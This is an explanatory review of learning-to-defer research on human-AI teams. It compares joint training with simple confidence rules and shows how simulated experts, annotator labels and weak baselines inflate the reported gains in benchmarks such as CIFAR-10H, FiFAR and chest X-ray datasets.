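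The advantage of joint training grew as the simulated radiologist's accuracy became more uneven. The table shows the difference between the methods' best AUROCs, averaged over the five conditions.

| Accuracy without devices | Accuracy with devices | Advantage of joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.007 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.015 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.027 |

The X-rays, the classifier and the training method are the same in every row, so the fourfold difference in the gain comes from the researchers' choice of expert. When they hid the left side of every X-ray from the models, all the methods did worse, but the gap between them remained.

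### The same average accuracy, different gains

A simulated expert's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it can add to a team. In an invented example, an AI classifies 1,000 photographs in ten equally common classes. It gets all 800 clear photographs and half of the 200 blurred ones right, for an accuracy of 90%. The human is right on 80% of photographs in every row below. The router can detect blur, and in the first row it can also identify the classes the human knows.

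| How the human's errors are spread | Human accuracy on clear photographs | Human accuracy on blurred photographs | Team errors | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 8 classes, always wrong on 2 | 80% | 80% | 20 | 8 points |
| Equally likely on every photograph | 80% | 80% | 40 | 6 points |
| Somewhat more likely on blurred ones | 85% | 60% | 80 | 2 points |
| Much more likely on blurred ones | 87.5% | 50% | 100 | None |

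In the first row, the human classifies the 160 blurred photographs in familiar classes without a mistake. The AI classifies the other 40 and gets 20 wrong. In the last row, the human is no better than the AI on the photographs where the AI needs help.

The usual simulated experts resemble the first two rows. Within a class or subgroup, they are as likely to be right on a confusing case as on an obvious one. Real people tend to make more mistakes on hard cases, as the human raters did on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Simulating experts this way therefore usually overstates the possible gain.

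Simulated experts can also make the team's possible gain look too small. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) criticises experts that are themselves trained models, like those of Madras and colleagues. Two models that share a learning method and most of their inputs may agree too often. The paper also objects to experts with fixed accuracy by class, because a router has to learn only one feature.

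Fixed rules also leave out fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Among the online workers who labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine who passed the attention checks but were more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. A router trained on average accuracy would keep sending cases to a tired person.

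### Labels that a program gives away

A simulated expert can label 50,000 training images for free. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that this hides one of the main obstacles to using learning to defer, which is getting answers from real experts. In their example, fraud analysts at an online shop review perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because the AI finds them difficult. Joint training would also need the analysts' answers on ordinary purchases, which nobody pays them to review. Mozannar and Sontag propose predicting the missing answers, but this may fail because the reviewed purchases differ systematically from the rest.

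Even the correct answers may be missing, because if the shop declines a purchase, it never finds out whether the purchase was fraudulent. Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the system, so it needs regular retraining. But the new data contains human answers only for the cases the system deferred to a person.

Workload is another problem. If one analyst is the best at every kind of case, a method that considers each case separately will send that analyst every deferred case. Reserving the analyst for the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong would work better. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes a method that assigns cases within each person's capacity.

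Leitão and colleagues also object that a classifier that specialises in the cases it keeps can't advise the analysts on those it defers. They recommend staged training instead.

### Fifty simulated fraud analysts

Several of the same researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, then built more realistic simulated experts. FiFAR contains one million synthetic applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the application:

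P(declines a legitimate application) = σ(b₀ − g · u(x))

P(accepts a fraudulent application) = σ(b₁ + g · u(x))

Here u(x) measures how innocent application x looks to that analyst. It is a weighted sum of the application's features and, for some analysts, the fraud model's score. The numbers b₀ and b₁ set the basic error rates, g sets how much the errors vary between applications, and σ converts the result into a probability. The analyst is therefore less likely to decline an innocent-looking application by mistake, but more likely to approve it if it is fraudulent.

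Alves and colleagues simulated four types of analyst. The standard type relies on about twelve features and the model's score. Of the other three, one relies on fewer features, one follows the model's score closely, and one wrongly declines older customers more often. Each analyst can handle only a limited number of cases, and some are absent in certain periods. The training data contains only one analyst's decision per application.

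In the tests, the fraud model declined the riskiest 5% of applications and sent the next riskiest to the analysts. The simplest system assigned these cases to analysts at random. Another estimated each analyst's errors and looked for the best way to assign a whole batch of cases. The table shows the total loss, which counts one missed fraud as much as about 19 wrongly declined applications. The fraud model alone had a loss of 918.

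| Analysts available | Random assignment | Assignment by estimated skill |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Few features | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Follow the model's score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Biased against older customers | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Adding the analysts reduced the loss considerably, but estimating their individual skills helped only when everyone on the team was the same one of the three simpler types. With standard or mixed teams, random assignment worked better than using the estimates. Alves and colleagues suggest that the simpler analysts are easier to model, and that the training data had too few fraud cases to estimate the others' skills well. The results support their complaint that simple simulated experts can make a method look better than it would with more complicated people.

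In these tests, the classifier stayed fixed and the systems differed only in which analyst got which case, so the results do not measure joint training. The tests also leave out established learning-to-defer methods, because Alves and colleagues found none that could account for individual workloads. The analysts are still simulated, and the researchers advise using real human decisions where they exist.

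Feedzai also released OpenL2D, the software for generating such data, with *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*. For advice systems, *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates users with varying expertise who accept or override an AI's recommendation in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices.

### Simulated experts in 2025 and 2026

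Recent papers still use the design from 2020. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) tested a system that adapts to a new expert after seeing a few of their answers. Each of the ten simulated experts knew some of the CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and was always wrong on the rest. The classifier, a deliberately small network, was 76.3% accurate. The main version of the system was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone when the experts knew two classes, 4.9 points more accurate when they knew five, and 12.7 points more accurate when they knew eight.

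Ramgolam and colleagues used eight classes for their main results because deferral is "both meaningful and beneficial" at that number. With eight classes, the experts alone were right on about 82% of images, so the team beat its better member by about 7 points, not 12.7.

*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) uses simulated specialists in dog breeds and in biological classes, alongside tests with real experts. Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 benchmark also uses both simulated and real experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated experts to sort news stories into four topics. Each expert starts out always right on two topics and guessing on the others, and the topics it knows then change over time. Mou and colleagues simulated experts to study fatigue, basing some of them on the accuracy of real annotators over a session.

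One reason researchers simulate experts is a shortage of data. A system that chooses among several experts needs each expert's answer on every test case. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two suitable public datasets of real decisions. One had 4,374 X-rays, and the other had 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 online workers, who each saw about 87 tweets.

Simulation also lets researchers calculate the best possible result and isolate a single flaw. Montreuil and colleagues generated cases with 24 largely redundant experts and known ideal decisions. The system trained with their own loss came within 0.02 points of the lowest possible error rate, while the one trained with an extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss was 34.8 points above it. Another test included a specialist in a rare kind of case. On cases that several experts got right, the system trained with their loss chose the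 specialist 99.4% of the time, and the one trained with the loss from *When More Experts Hurt* never did. Recorded labels could hardly have shown these faults so clearly, because nobody knows the ideal decision for each case.

The gap between two methods may not be the same size with people as with simulated experts. In Montreuil and colleagues' comparison of loss functions, the best and worst were 21.6 points apart in team accuracy with 32 simulated experts on CIFAR-10. The same two were 1.6 points apart with 20 human answers per image on CIFAR-10H, where always deferring already gives about 95% accuracy.

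## How large are the gains on real annotators' labels?

Most of the advantage of joint training disappears when real people's recorded labels replace the simulated expert. The best evidence is a 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, which tested the same methods on both kinds of data. Training with their realizable loss gave about 5 points higher accuracy than the better of the two confidence rules on three tasks with simulated experts, but 0.2 points lower accuracy on nine tasks with real people's answers.

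### How recorded labels become a benchmark

Five datasets in the benchmark contain recorded labels. Mozannar and colleagues randomly split each one into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Person's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 10,000 | 10 | An online worker's label | The original CIFAR-10 label |
| ImageNet-16H (distorted photographs) | 1,200, at four levels of distortion | 16 | A label collected for a separate study | The original image label |
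| Hate speech (tweets) | 25,000 | 3 | One annotator, drawn at random | The consensus of the same annotators |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 1,000 | 2 | A layperson's prediction | Whether the defendant reoffended |
| NIH chest X-rays | 4,000 | 2 for each of four conditions | One radiologist, drawn at random | The consensus of the same radiologists |

CIFAR-10H has by far the most human labels per photograph. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), 2,571 people each labelled 200 photographs, which gave every photograph between 47 and 63 labels. The average person was right 94.87% of the time.

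### When the human helped decide the true answer

According to *Too Much of the Same* (2026), each tweet in the hate-speech data has three annotations, and the majority vote counts as the true answer. The benchmark's "human" is one of those three annotators, so their label always matches a unanimous vote and has a two-in-three chance of matching a two-to-one vote.

This can make a person look much more accurate than they are. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. All three agree on 25% of questions, and two of the three form the majority on the rest, so a randomly chosen member of the group matches the majority on 25% + ⅔ × 75% = 75% of questions. A fourth person tossing a coin would match it on only 50%. The table shows the same calculation for more skilled people whose errors are independent.

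| Each person's real accuracy | Measured accuracy of one of the three voters | Measured accuracy of a fourth person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 94% |

The distortion is largest on ambiguous cases, where a classifier is also likely to be unsure and a router likely to defer. It therefore makes any method that defers look better, which inflates the gain from teamwork but doesn't clearly favor joint training over a confidence rule.

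In the hate-speech data, annotators were unanimous on only 26% of the posts labelled as hate speech, as Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. If the other votes split two to one, an annotator drawn at random would match the "true" answer on about 75% of those posts, even if the disagreements were pure chance.

Mozannar and colleagues describe a safer design, in which several radiologists agree on the true answer and a radiologist outside that group serves as the "human". But their list of datasets shows that the X-ray tasks in the benchmark don't use this design.

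### A different person on each case

Each CIFAR-10H annotator labelled only 2% of the photographs. If a benchmark draws one label at random for each photograph, its "human" is usually a different person from one photograph to the next, which hides individual strengths. Suppose one annotator recognises every cat and 80% of dogs, and another recognises every dog and 80% of cats. Labels drawn at random from the two are right for 90% of cats and 90% of dogs, so a router can't learn which person to ask about which animal.

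Some experiments with CIFAR-10H use answers that no individual gave. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* proposes a method that assesses each expert on 800 labels, four times as many as any annotator provided, so no expert can be a single annotator. The rival methods in that study also needed human answers for the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which CIFAR-10H doesn't cover. The researchers generated those answers from how often people confuse one class with another, without accounting for how hard each photograph is.

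Dang and colleagues changed the data even more. They pooled the annotators into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added noise so that each expert knew only four of the ten classes well. The resulting experts labeled about 44% of photographs correctly, which is roughly the score of someone who is 95% accurate on four classes and guesses randomly on the other six. Although their labels began as real annotations, these experts behave much like the simulated ones in earlier studies.

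In one test, Mou and colleagues avoided mixing different people's answers by replaying a single annotator's 200 answers in their original order. With so few answers, each one changes the measured accuracy by half a percentage point. Their main results come from 20,000 simulated sequences instead.

### Results of the 2023 benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set no penalty for asking the human, so the table shows accuracy alone. The last column compares the realizable loss with whichever confidence rule did better on that task.

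| Task | Realizable loss (2023) | Mozannar and Sontag's loss (2020) | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison | Realizable loss minus better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect team possible | 97.9% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% | +6.1 |
| Synthetic, no perfect team | 87.9% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 83.6% | +4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert who knows 5 classes | 79.5% | 78.5% | 74.7% | 62.1% | +4.8 |
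| **Average of the three** | **88.4%** | **83.5%** | **80.9%** | **79.2%** | **+5.1** |
| COMPAS | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.8% | 67.7% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | +0.1 |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5% | 87.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2% | 79.1% | 80.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 |
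| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5% | 70.7% | 75.6% | 74.3% | −0.1 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% | −0.2 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 89.9% | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| **Average of the nine** | **86.5%** | **85.4%** | **86.6%** | **86.2%** | **−0.2** |

On the nine real tasks, the realizable loss beat the confidence comparison by an average of 0.3 points and trailed the confidence threshold by about 0.1. It beat both rules on only three tasks. These margins are small given the size of the test sets. An ImageNet-16H test set has about 240 photographs, so each photograph accounts for about 0.4 points.

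Mozannar and Sontag's loss scored an average of 0.8 points below the confidence comparison. About half of that gap comes from the most distorted photographs, where it scored 3.6 points lower.

Four of the nine rows come from ImageNet-16H, so it strongly affects the averages. If each of the five datasets counts equally, the realizable loss beats the confidence comparison by only 0.1 points and is almost level with the confidence threshold.

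The table also leaves out two of the four X-ray tasks. Mozannar and colleagues report these in an appendix, where no method produced a team more accurate than the radiologist alone. Their own system sent every X-ray in those two tasks to the radiologist. On the collapsed-lung task, the confidence comparison and three other methods all scored 97.8%, perhaps because they also sent every X-ray to the radiologist.

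The near tie with the confidence threshold may partly reflect how Mozannar and colleagues tuned the mix of realizable loss and ordinary accuracy loss. They found that the system behaves just like a confidence threshold when the realizable loss has little weight. Tuning can therefore produce that same rule when adapting to the human doesn't help.

*Too Much of the Same* found that all three methods also defer similar kinds of cases. In tests on real annotators' labels, they tended to defer cases from classes that were rare in the training data. When the researchers made one class of tweet artificially scarce, its reported proportion rose from 47.2% to 92.5% with the realizable loss, from 47.4% to 91.9% with the confidence threshold, and from 50.2% to 89.8% with the confidence comparison.

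Mozannar and colleagues conclude that their loss matches or beats other methods on real data. That conclusion is about right on average, but the loss trailed the confidence threshold by one point on one set of photographs and another joint method by 1.2 points on COMPAS. They also observe that teams were often more accurate than either the human or the classifier alone, usually when each handled some of the cases.

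They advise trying the confidence comparison first, because it is simple and often performs well. They recommend an exact search when data is limited and a linear model is suitable. They recommend the realizable loss more broadly for maximising accuracy, and say it performs best when model size is limited.

### Why the simulated tasks favored joint training

Mozannar and colleagues designed the synthetic data to reward specialisation. One random boundary separates the human's cases from the classifier's, and another determines the correct answers on the classifier's side. On the human's side, the correct answers are random, so no classifier can learn them. In the version where a perfect team is possible, the simulated human knows them all. As in the four-corner example, joint training lets a linear classifier ignore the cases the human handles.

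Joint training also did better with the class-based expert on CIFAR-10, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The realizable loss beat the confidence threshold by 4.8 points and the confidence comparison by 17.4 points, so a paper that included only the confidence comparison could have reported a gain more than three times as large.

Success on simulated tasks didn't predict success on real ones. A loss based on the work of Madras and colleagues had the highest accuracy on the first synthetic task, at 99.2%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 55.0%, the same as the simulated expert's expected score alone, so it probably deferred every photograph to the expert. It averaged 83.6% on the nine real tasks, the lowest of the seven methods.

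Okati and colleagues' method, which did best in their own tests on galaxies, averaged 83.9% on the real tasks. Mozannar and colleagues explain that the method relies on the probability of each possible human answer, but their benchmark has only one human answer per case.

The simulated and real tasks differ in their classifiers as well as their human labels. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a small three-layer network, while the real image tasks used large pretrained networks, for which specialising matters less. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of the lost advantage is due to real human errors and how much to better classifiers. COMPAS provides some evidence, because its human answers were real but its classifier and router were both linear, and the realizable loss still did slightly worse than both rules. But COMPAS is one small dataset, and all seven methods scored between 66.2%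 and 68.2% on it.

### Joint training on records of past choices

Gao and colleagues compared joint and staged training on a harder problem, in which the data include the outcome of the choice a person made but not the outcomes of the alternatives. For example, a lender knows whether a customer repaid a loan at the interest rate offered, but not what would have happened at a different rate.

Their method gives more weight to choices that people rarely make. If people choose an action in one out of five similar cases, each record of that action counts five times, to stand in for the cases where they chose something else. Joint training maximises the sum, over all records, of

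d(x) · (r − C) + (1 − d(x)) · r · π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

Here d(x) is the probability of asking the human, C is the cost of asking, and r is the reward that the human's past action, a, earned. The AI would choose a with probability π(a|x), and the human with probability π₀(a|x).

Gao and colleagues tested this with real human answers by treating each label as a choice, with a correct label earning one more unit of reward than a wrong one. The table shows the total reward on the test cases. The Focus dataset contains text from biomedical journals, and each item in the MLC dataset can have several correct labels.

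| Dataset | Test cases | Staged training | Joint training | Joint advantage per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus, with a cost of 0.05 per question | 300 | 231.3 | 237.5 | 2.1 |
| MLC | 104 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Hate speech | 441 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10H | 3,000 | 2,779.2 | 2,779.2 | 0.0 |

On MLC, the AI alone earned 66.5, so staged training already provided more than four fifths of the team's gain over the AI alone. That staged result used a classifier with only two hidden units. With eight, staged training earned 86.3 and joint training 86.4, so the remaining advantage of joint training almost disappeared, in line with the theory.

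On Focus, Gao and colleagues chose the cost of 0.05 because it gave the human and AI room to complement each other. With no cost, joint training earned 250.3, the same as always asking a human, while staged training earned 231.5. With a cost of 0.1, joint training led by 8.7, or 2.9 per 100 cases. At costs of 0.3 or more, it had no advantage.

The jointly trained system earned more when each question cost 0.1 (239.7) than when it cost 0.05 (237.5). The system trained at 0.1 would have earned at least 239.7 at the lower cost by making the same decisions, so joint training didn't produce the best available system at 0.05.

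The "human" in these comparisons is one of five annotators, chosen at random. Their accuracies were 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64%. Because all five labelled every item, Gao and colleagues could also train a router to choose among them. The router never chose the weakest annotator, and at a cost of 0.05 it raised the reward from 237.5 to 257.3, a much larger improvement than joint training had made over staged training.

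But the best annotator alone would have done better than the team. At 93% accuracy, that person would get about 279 of the 300 test cases right, which is worth about 264 after the cost of asking. The team looks successful because it is compared with an average human.

On CIFAR-10H, Gao and colleagues also tried using the cases where people almost always choose the same answer, assuming that the answers nobody chose were wrong. This gave the AI information missing from the original records. The assumption was safe for the 4,308 photographs with the most consistent answers, because people were right on 99.95% of them. With the extra information, the AI alone got about 29 more answers right out of 3,000. Joint training then beat staged training by about 9 correct answers, or 0.3 percentage points. On the tweets, staged training was slightly ahead when the same technique was used.

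### Radiologists' answers in 2026

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested staged deferral on real radiologists' answers in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Their main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read both with and without help from an AI. Up to ten radiologists took part, but different groups read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their answers into one composite "meta-expert".

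They also used two larger collections of X-rays with real human answers, and simulated the AI by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a rate that depended on the medical condition. The table shows the best result for a router that chooses between the AI and the human, and for one that can also send the human the case along with the AI's answer.

| Dataset | AI | AI alone | Human alone | Choice between AI and human | With the option of showing the AI's answer |
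|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | Real | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | Simulated | 91.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | Simulated | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

With a real AI and real human answers, ordinary deferral gained nothing. With a simulated AI, it beat the better of the human and the AI by 4.0 points on CheXpert and 1.3 points on VinDr-CXR. Simulating the AI probably makes deferral easier for the same reason as simulating the human. Another explanation for the failure on Collab-CXR, offered by Sun and colleagues, is that the dataset was too small for the router to learn from.

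The jump to 97.5% with the extra option is surprising, because radiologists who always had the AI's help were right only 92.3% of the time. One router reached 97.4% when its only input was the name of the condition, so it had to treat every X-ray the same way for a given condition. Switching could gain five points over always using any one option only if the best option varied greatly between conditions, yet switching between just the AI and the unaided radiologists gained nothing. The result needs confirmation on a larger set of real readings, especially since the AI-assisted radiologists' answers were simulated on the other two datasets.

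None of these systems used joint training, but Sun and colleagues compared ways of training the router. On Collab-CXR, a simple network trained to predict which options would be correct reached 97.5%. A network trained with a surrogate loss designed for deferral reached 94.4% at best, and about 92% when it also used X-ray features.

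## How strong are simple confidence rules?

In the 2023 benchmark, joint training roughly tied with two simple rules on real annotators' labels. Even the confidence threshold, which uses no information about the human, can do well because a router only has to rank cases correctly, and the classifier's uncertainty often gives the right ranking.

### When the classifier's doubt is enough

The benefit of deferring a case to a human is the human's chance of being right minus the classifier's. If the human is about equally accurate on every case, only the classifier's chance varies, so deferring helps most where the classifier's confidence is lowest.

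Suppose an AI misreads 200 of 1,000 scans, and its confidence is a reliable guide to which ones. Three radiologists would each misread 120 of the same 1,000 scans, but their errors would fall on different scans.

| AI's confidence (250 scans per row) | AI's errors | Steady radiologist's errors | Errors of a radiologist who finds the same scans hard | Specialist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
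| High | 30 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Low | 60 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Lowest | 100 | 30 | 60 | 105 |

If the radiologist has time for 250 scans, a threshold sends them the bottom row. This avoids 70 errors with the steady radiologist and 40 with the one who finds the same scans hard. For both, sending any other row would avoid fewer errors. With the specialist, sending the bottom row adds 5 errors, for a total of 205. Sending the "low" row instead would reduce the total to 145, and a confidence comparison could identify that row given a good estimate of the specialist's accuracy.

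A threshold can therefore still work when human accuracy falls on hard scans, as long as it falls more slowly than the AI's.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved a general condition under which a confidence threshold works as well as the best rule. They studied cascades, in which a small model passes some cases to a larger, more expensive one, but the same mathematics applies when the second party is a human expert. The best rule weighs the second party's advantage in accuracy against the cost of asking, whereas a threshold uses only the first model's chance of being right. The threshold still gives the best possible accuracy at every rate of deferral if ranking cases by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by the first model's advantage over the second party. This result assumes that the true chances are known,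 whereas a real confidence score only estimates them.

Mozannar and Sontag's X-ray experiments fit this condition. When their simulated radiologist was 70% accurate on every X-ray, the threshold and the confidence comparison performed equally well. When the radiologist's accuracy varied between X-rays, joint training beat the threshold by about twice as much as it beat the confidence comparison.

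### Where a threshold fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a network trained on every class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a bigger network trained as a specialist on all the dog photographs and a varying share of the others. When the bigger network was trained on all the other photographs too, comparing the two networks' confidence was little better than using a threshold on the first network's confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the threshold kept sending it photographs it classified poorly, and the comparison did much better.

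A threshold also wastes effort on cases that nobody can get right. In another test, the researchers gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes. The first network had low confidence on those classes, so the threshold passed them to a second network, which could also only guess. Similarly, people were no more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the questions where its confidence was lowest.

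A third failure occurred when some classes were rare in training but common in the test. The larger network handled these classes better, but the small network's confidence didn't reflect that.

In all three settings, accuracy improved when a small extra network learned to predict which model would be right. But when the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs, its strengths were harder to predict, and one learned rule that fitted its training data well failed on new images. If the second party's errors can't be predicted at all, the best estimate of its accuracy is a constant, and the learned rule becomes a simple confidence threshold again. This may be why modelling the human helps less with real annotators than with programmed experts.

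### Can training improve on plain confidence?

Researchers in selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, have compared confidence thresholds with learned alternatives for years. The standard baseline is softmax response, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes as the first method in the field. The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Under softmax response, the model answers only when the highest of these probabilities, used as its confidence, reaches a threshold.

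Later methods train the network to abstain. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes two of the best known, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. SelectiveNet adds a separate output that determines whether the network answers, and Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" as an extra class, much as Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds "defer".

Early results favored learned abstention. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), the new method had a 1.93% error rate when it answered 90% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response. But its classifier was also better when it answered every image (6.05% error compared with 6.79%), and the figures for the other two methods came from earlier papers.

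Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the competing methods in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. They averaged each method's error rate on the answered images over all possible thresholds. The table shows errors per 1,000 answered images when the test images resembled the training images. "Dropout" means averaging 50 predictions from one network with random parts switched off each time, and ConfidNet is a network trained to estimate the probability of the true class.

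| Images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, own score | Deep Gamblers, softmax with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 54.8 |
| BREEDS (objects and animals) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 7.05 |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.29 |
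| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 4.63 |

Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was best or nearly best on most test sets, including those with blurred or otherwise altered images. The tissue slides were an exception, though results there varied a lot between runs. Other methods were sometimes better at spotting images from classes absent from training.

The last two columns use the same kind of network, trained with the Deep Gamblers loss. On five of the six datasets, that network made fewer errors when it chose which images to answer by softmax confidence than when it used its abstention score. The training therefore seems to have improved the classifier more than the selection of images. *Towards Better Selective Classification* reaches the same conclusion about SelectiveNet and similar methods, and recommends selecting by the classifier's own scores.

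Two other comparisons had similar results. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 18 methods. In one set of its results, the error rate at 90% coverage was 10.3% for softmax response and 11.4% for SelectiveNet, a difference within the margins of error. Using softmax confidence on the SelectiveNet network gave 10.4%. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax across a wide range of medical images.

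This evidence suggests that training rarely produces a better measure of the classifier's uncertainty. Its relevance to human-AI teams is limited, because a model that abstains has no partner whose strengths a router could learn, so the evidence does not show that modelling a specialist is useless.

### Deferral without training

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* proposes a confidence rule for teams with many people. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of plausible labels. The method calibrates these sets on a separate batch of labelled images so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 99%. If the set has one label, the AI answers. If it has several, such as "cat" and "dog", the image goes to the annotator with the best record of telling them apart. The classifier and router need no training on human answers, but the rule needs each annotator's past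 answers.

The table shows the best results on CIFAR-10H with one of the three networks that *No Need for Learning to Defer?* tested.

| Who decides | Share of images sent to people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | 92.39% |
| Random annotator | 100% | 94.87% |
| Most accurate annotator available | 100% | 98.95% |
| AI if the set has one label, otherwise a random annotator | 26% | 96.91% |
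| AI if the set has one label, otherwise the most accurate annotator | 67% | 99.03% |
| AI if the set has one label, otherwise the annotator best at those labels | 63% | 99.57% |

Like a confidence threshold, deferring to a random annotator uses no information about individual people. It still beat both the AI and the average annotator by at least 2 points while sending people only about a quarter of the images. Most of the remaining gain came from choosing among the 47 or more people who had labelled each image, which few workplaces could do.

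The 99.57% is also optimistic, because the researchers reported whichever setting gave the highest accuracy and assessed each annotator on every available label except the one for the image being tested. As they used fewer labels, accuracy eventually fell below that of the most accurate annotator. They didn't test any trained deferral method, so the results can't show that training is unnecessary.

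On ImageNet-16H, the best result was 99.40%, compared with 99.14% for the AI alone, a gain of about half an image in a test set of 200. The annotators had also labelled distorted photographs, while the AI saw clear ones.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10H

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag's loss beat the confidence comparison on CIFAR-10H by 1.2 points (96.29% to 95.09%). When Mozannar and colleagues ran both methods again in 2023, the loss trailed by 0.8 points (96.0% to 96.8%). The change came mostly from the confidence comparison, which scored 1.7 points higher than in 2020, while the loss scored 0.3 points lower.

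| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with human answers | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Training images without human answers | 50,000 | None |
| Network | Trained for the experiment | Pretrained, then adjusted |
| Weight α in the joint loss | 1 | Tuned on separate images |
| Test images | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Random splits of the data | 10 | 5 |

For joint training in 2020, Mozannar and Sontag used predictions in place of the 50,000 missing human answers. For the confidence comparison, they used only the 5,000 real answers to learn about the human. In 2023, both methods had a real human answer for every training image.

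The pretrained network is another plausible cause, since better image features could improve both the classifier's confidence and the estimate of the human's accuracy. But the researchers changed the network, the data and the tuning together, so we can't tell from the two results which change mattered. Running both methods on the 2020 data with the pretrained network would separate the effect of the network from that of the data.

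The 2020 confidence comparison was also a weak baseline because, with no penalty for asking, it was slightly less accurate than sending every image to the simulated annotator. The annotator's answers came from the recorded labels and were right on 95.22% of images on average.

### How baselines get handicapped

A weak classifier can exaggerate the value of joint training even when every method uses the same one. For their main CIFAR-10 test, Mozannar and Sontag used a smaller version of a type of network that can reach 96.2% accuracy, and they trained it without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). It reached 90.47%. They wanted to compare methods on a fixed model, but the weaker network left a team up to 9.5 points to gain over the AI, while the full version would have left at most 3.8.

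A baseline that has to train two networks is at a disadvantage when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images, the confidence comparison sent only 27% of images to an expert who was perfect on half of all images, so it kept at least 23% of all images even though the expert was certain to get them right. Its classifier was right on only 59% of the images it kept. The second network probably had too few examples to learn which images the expert would get right. A fairer version could have reused the classifier's features to predict the expert's accuracy.

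Missing calibration is a particular problem for the confidence comparison because it relies on two models' confidence estimates. Suppose a classifier is 98% confident on a group of scans but right on 80%, while the radiologist is right on 90%. The rule will still assign those scans to the classifier, even if its estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is perfect. A threshold is less vulnerable because engineers can raise it. Mozannar and Sontag mention calibrating the baselines for their X-ray tests but not for their image tests, where they trained the CIFAR-10 network until it fitted every training image, which often makes networks overconfident.

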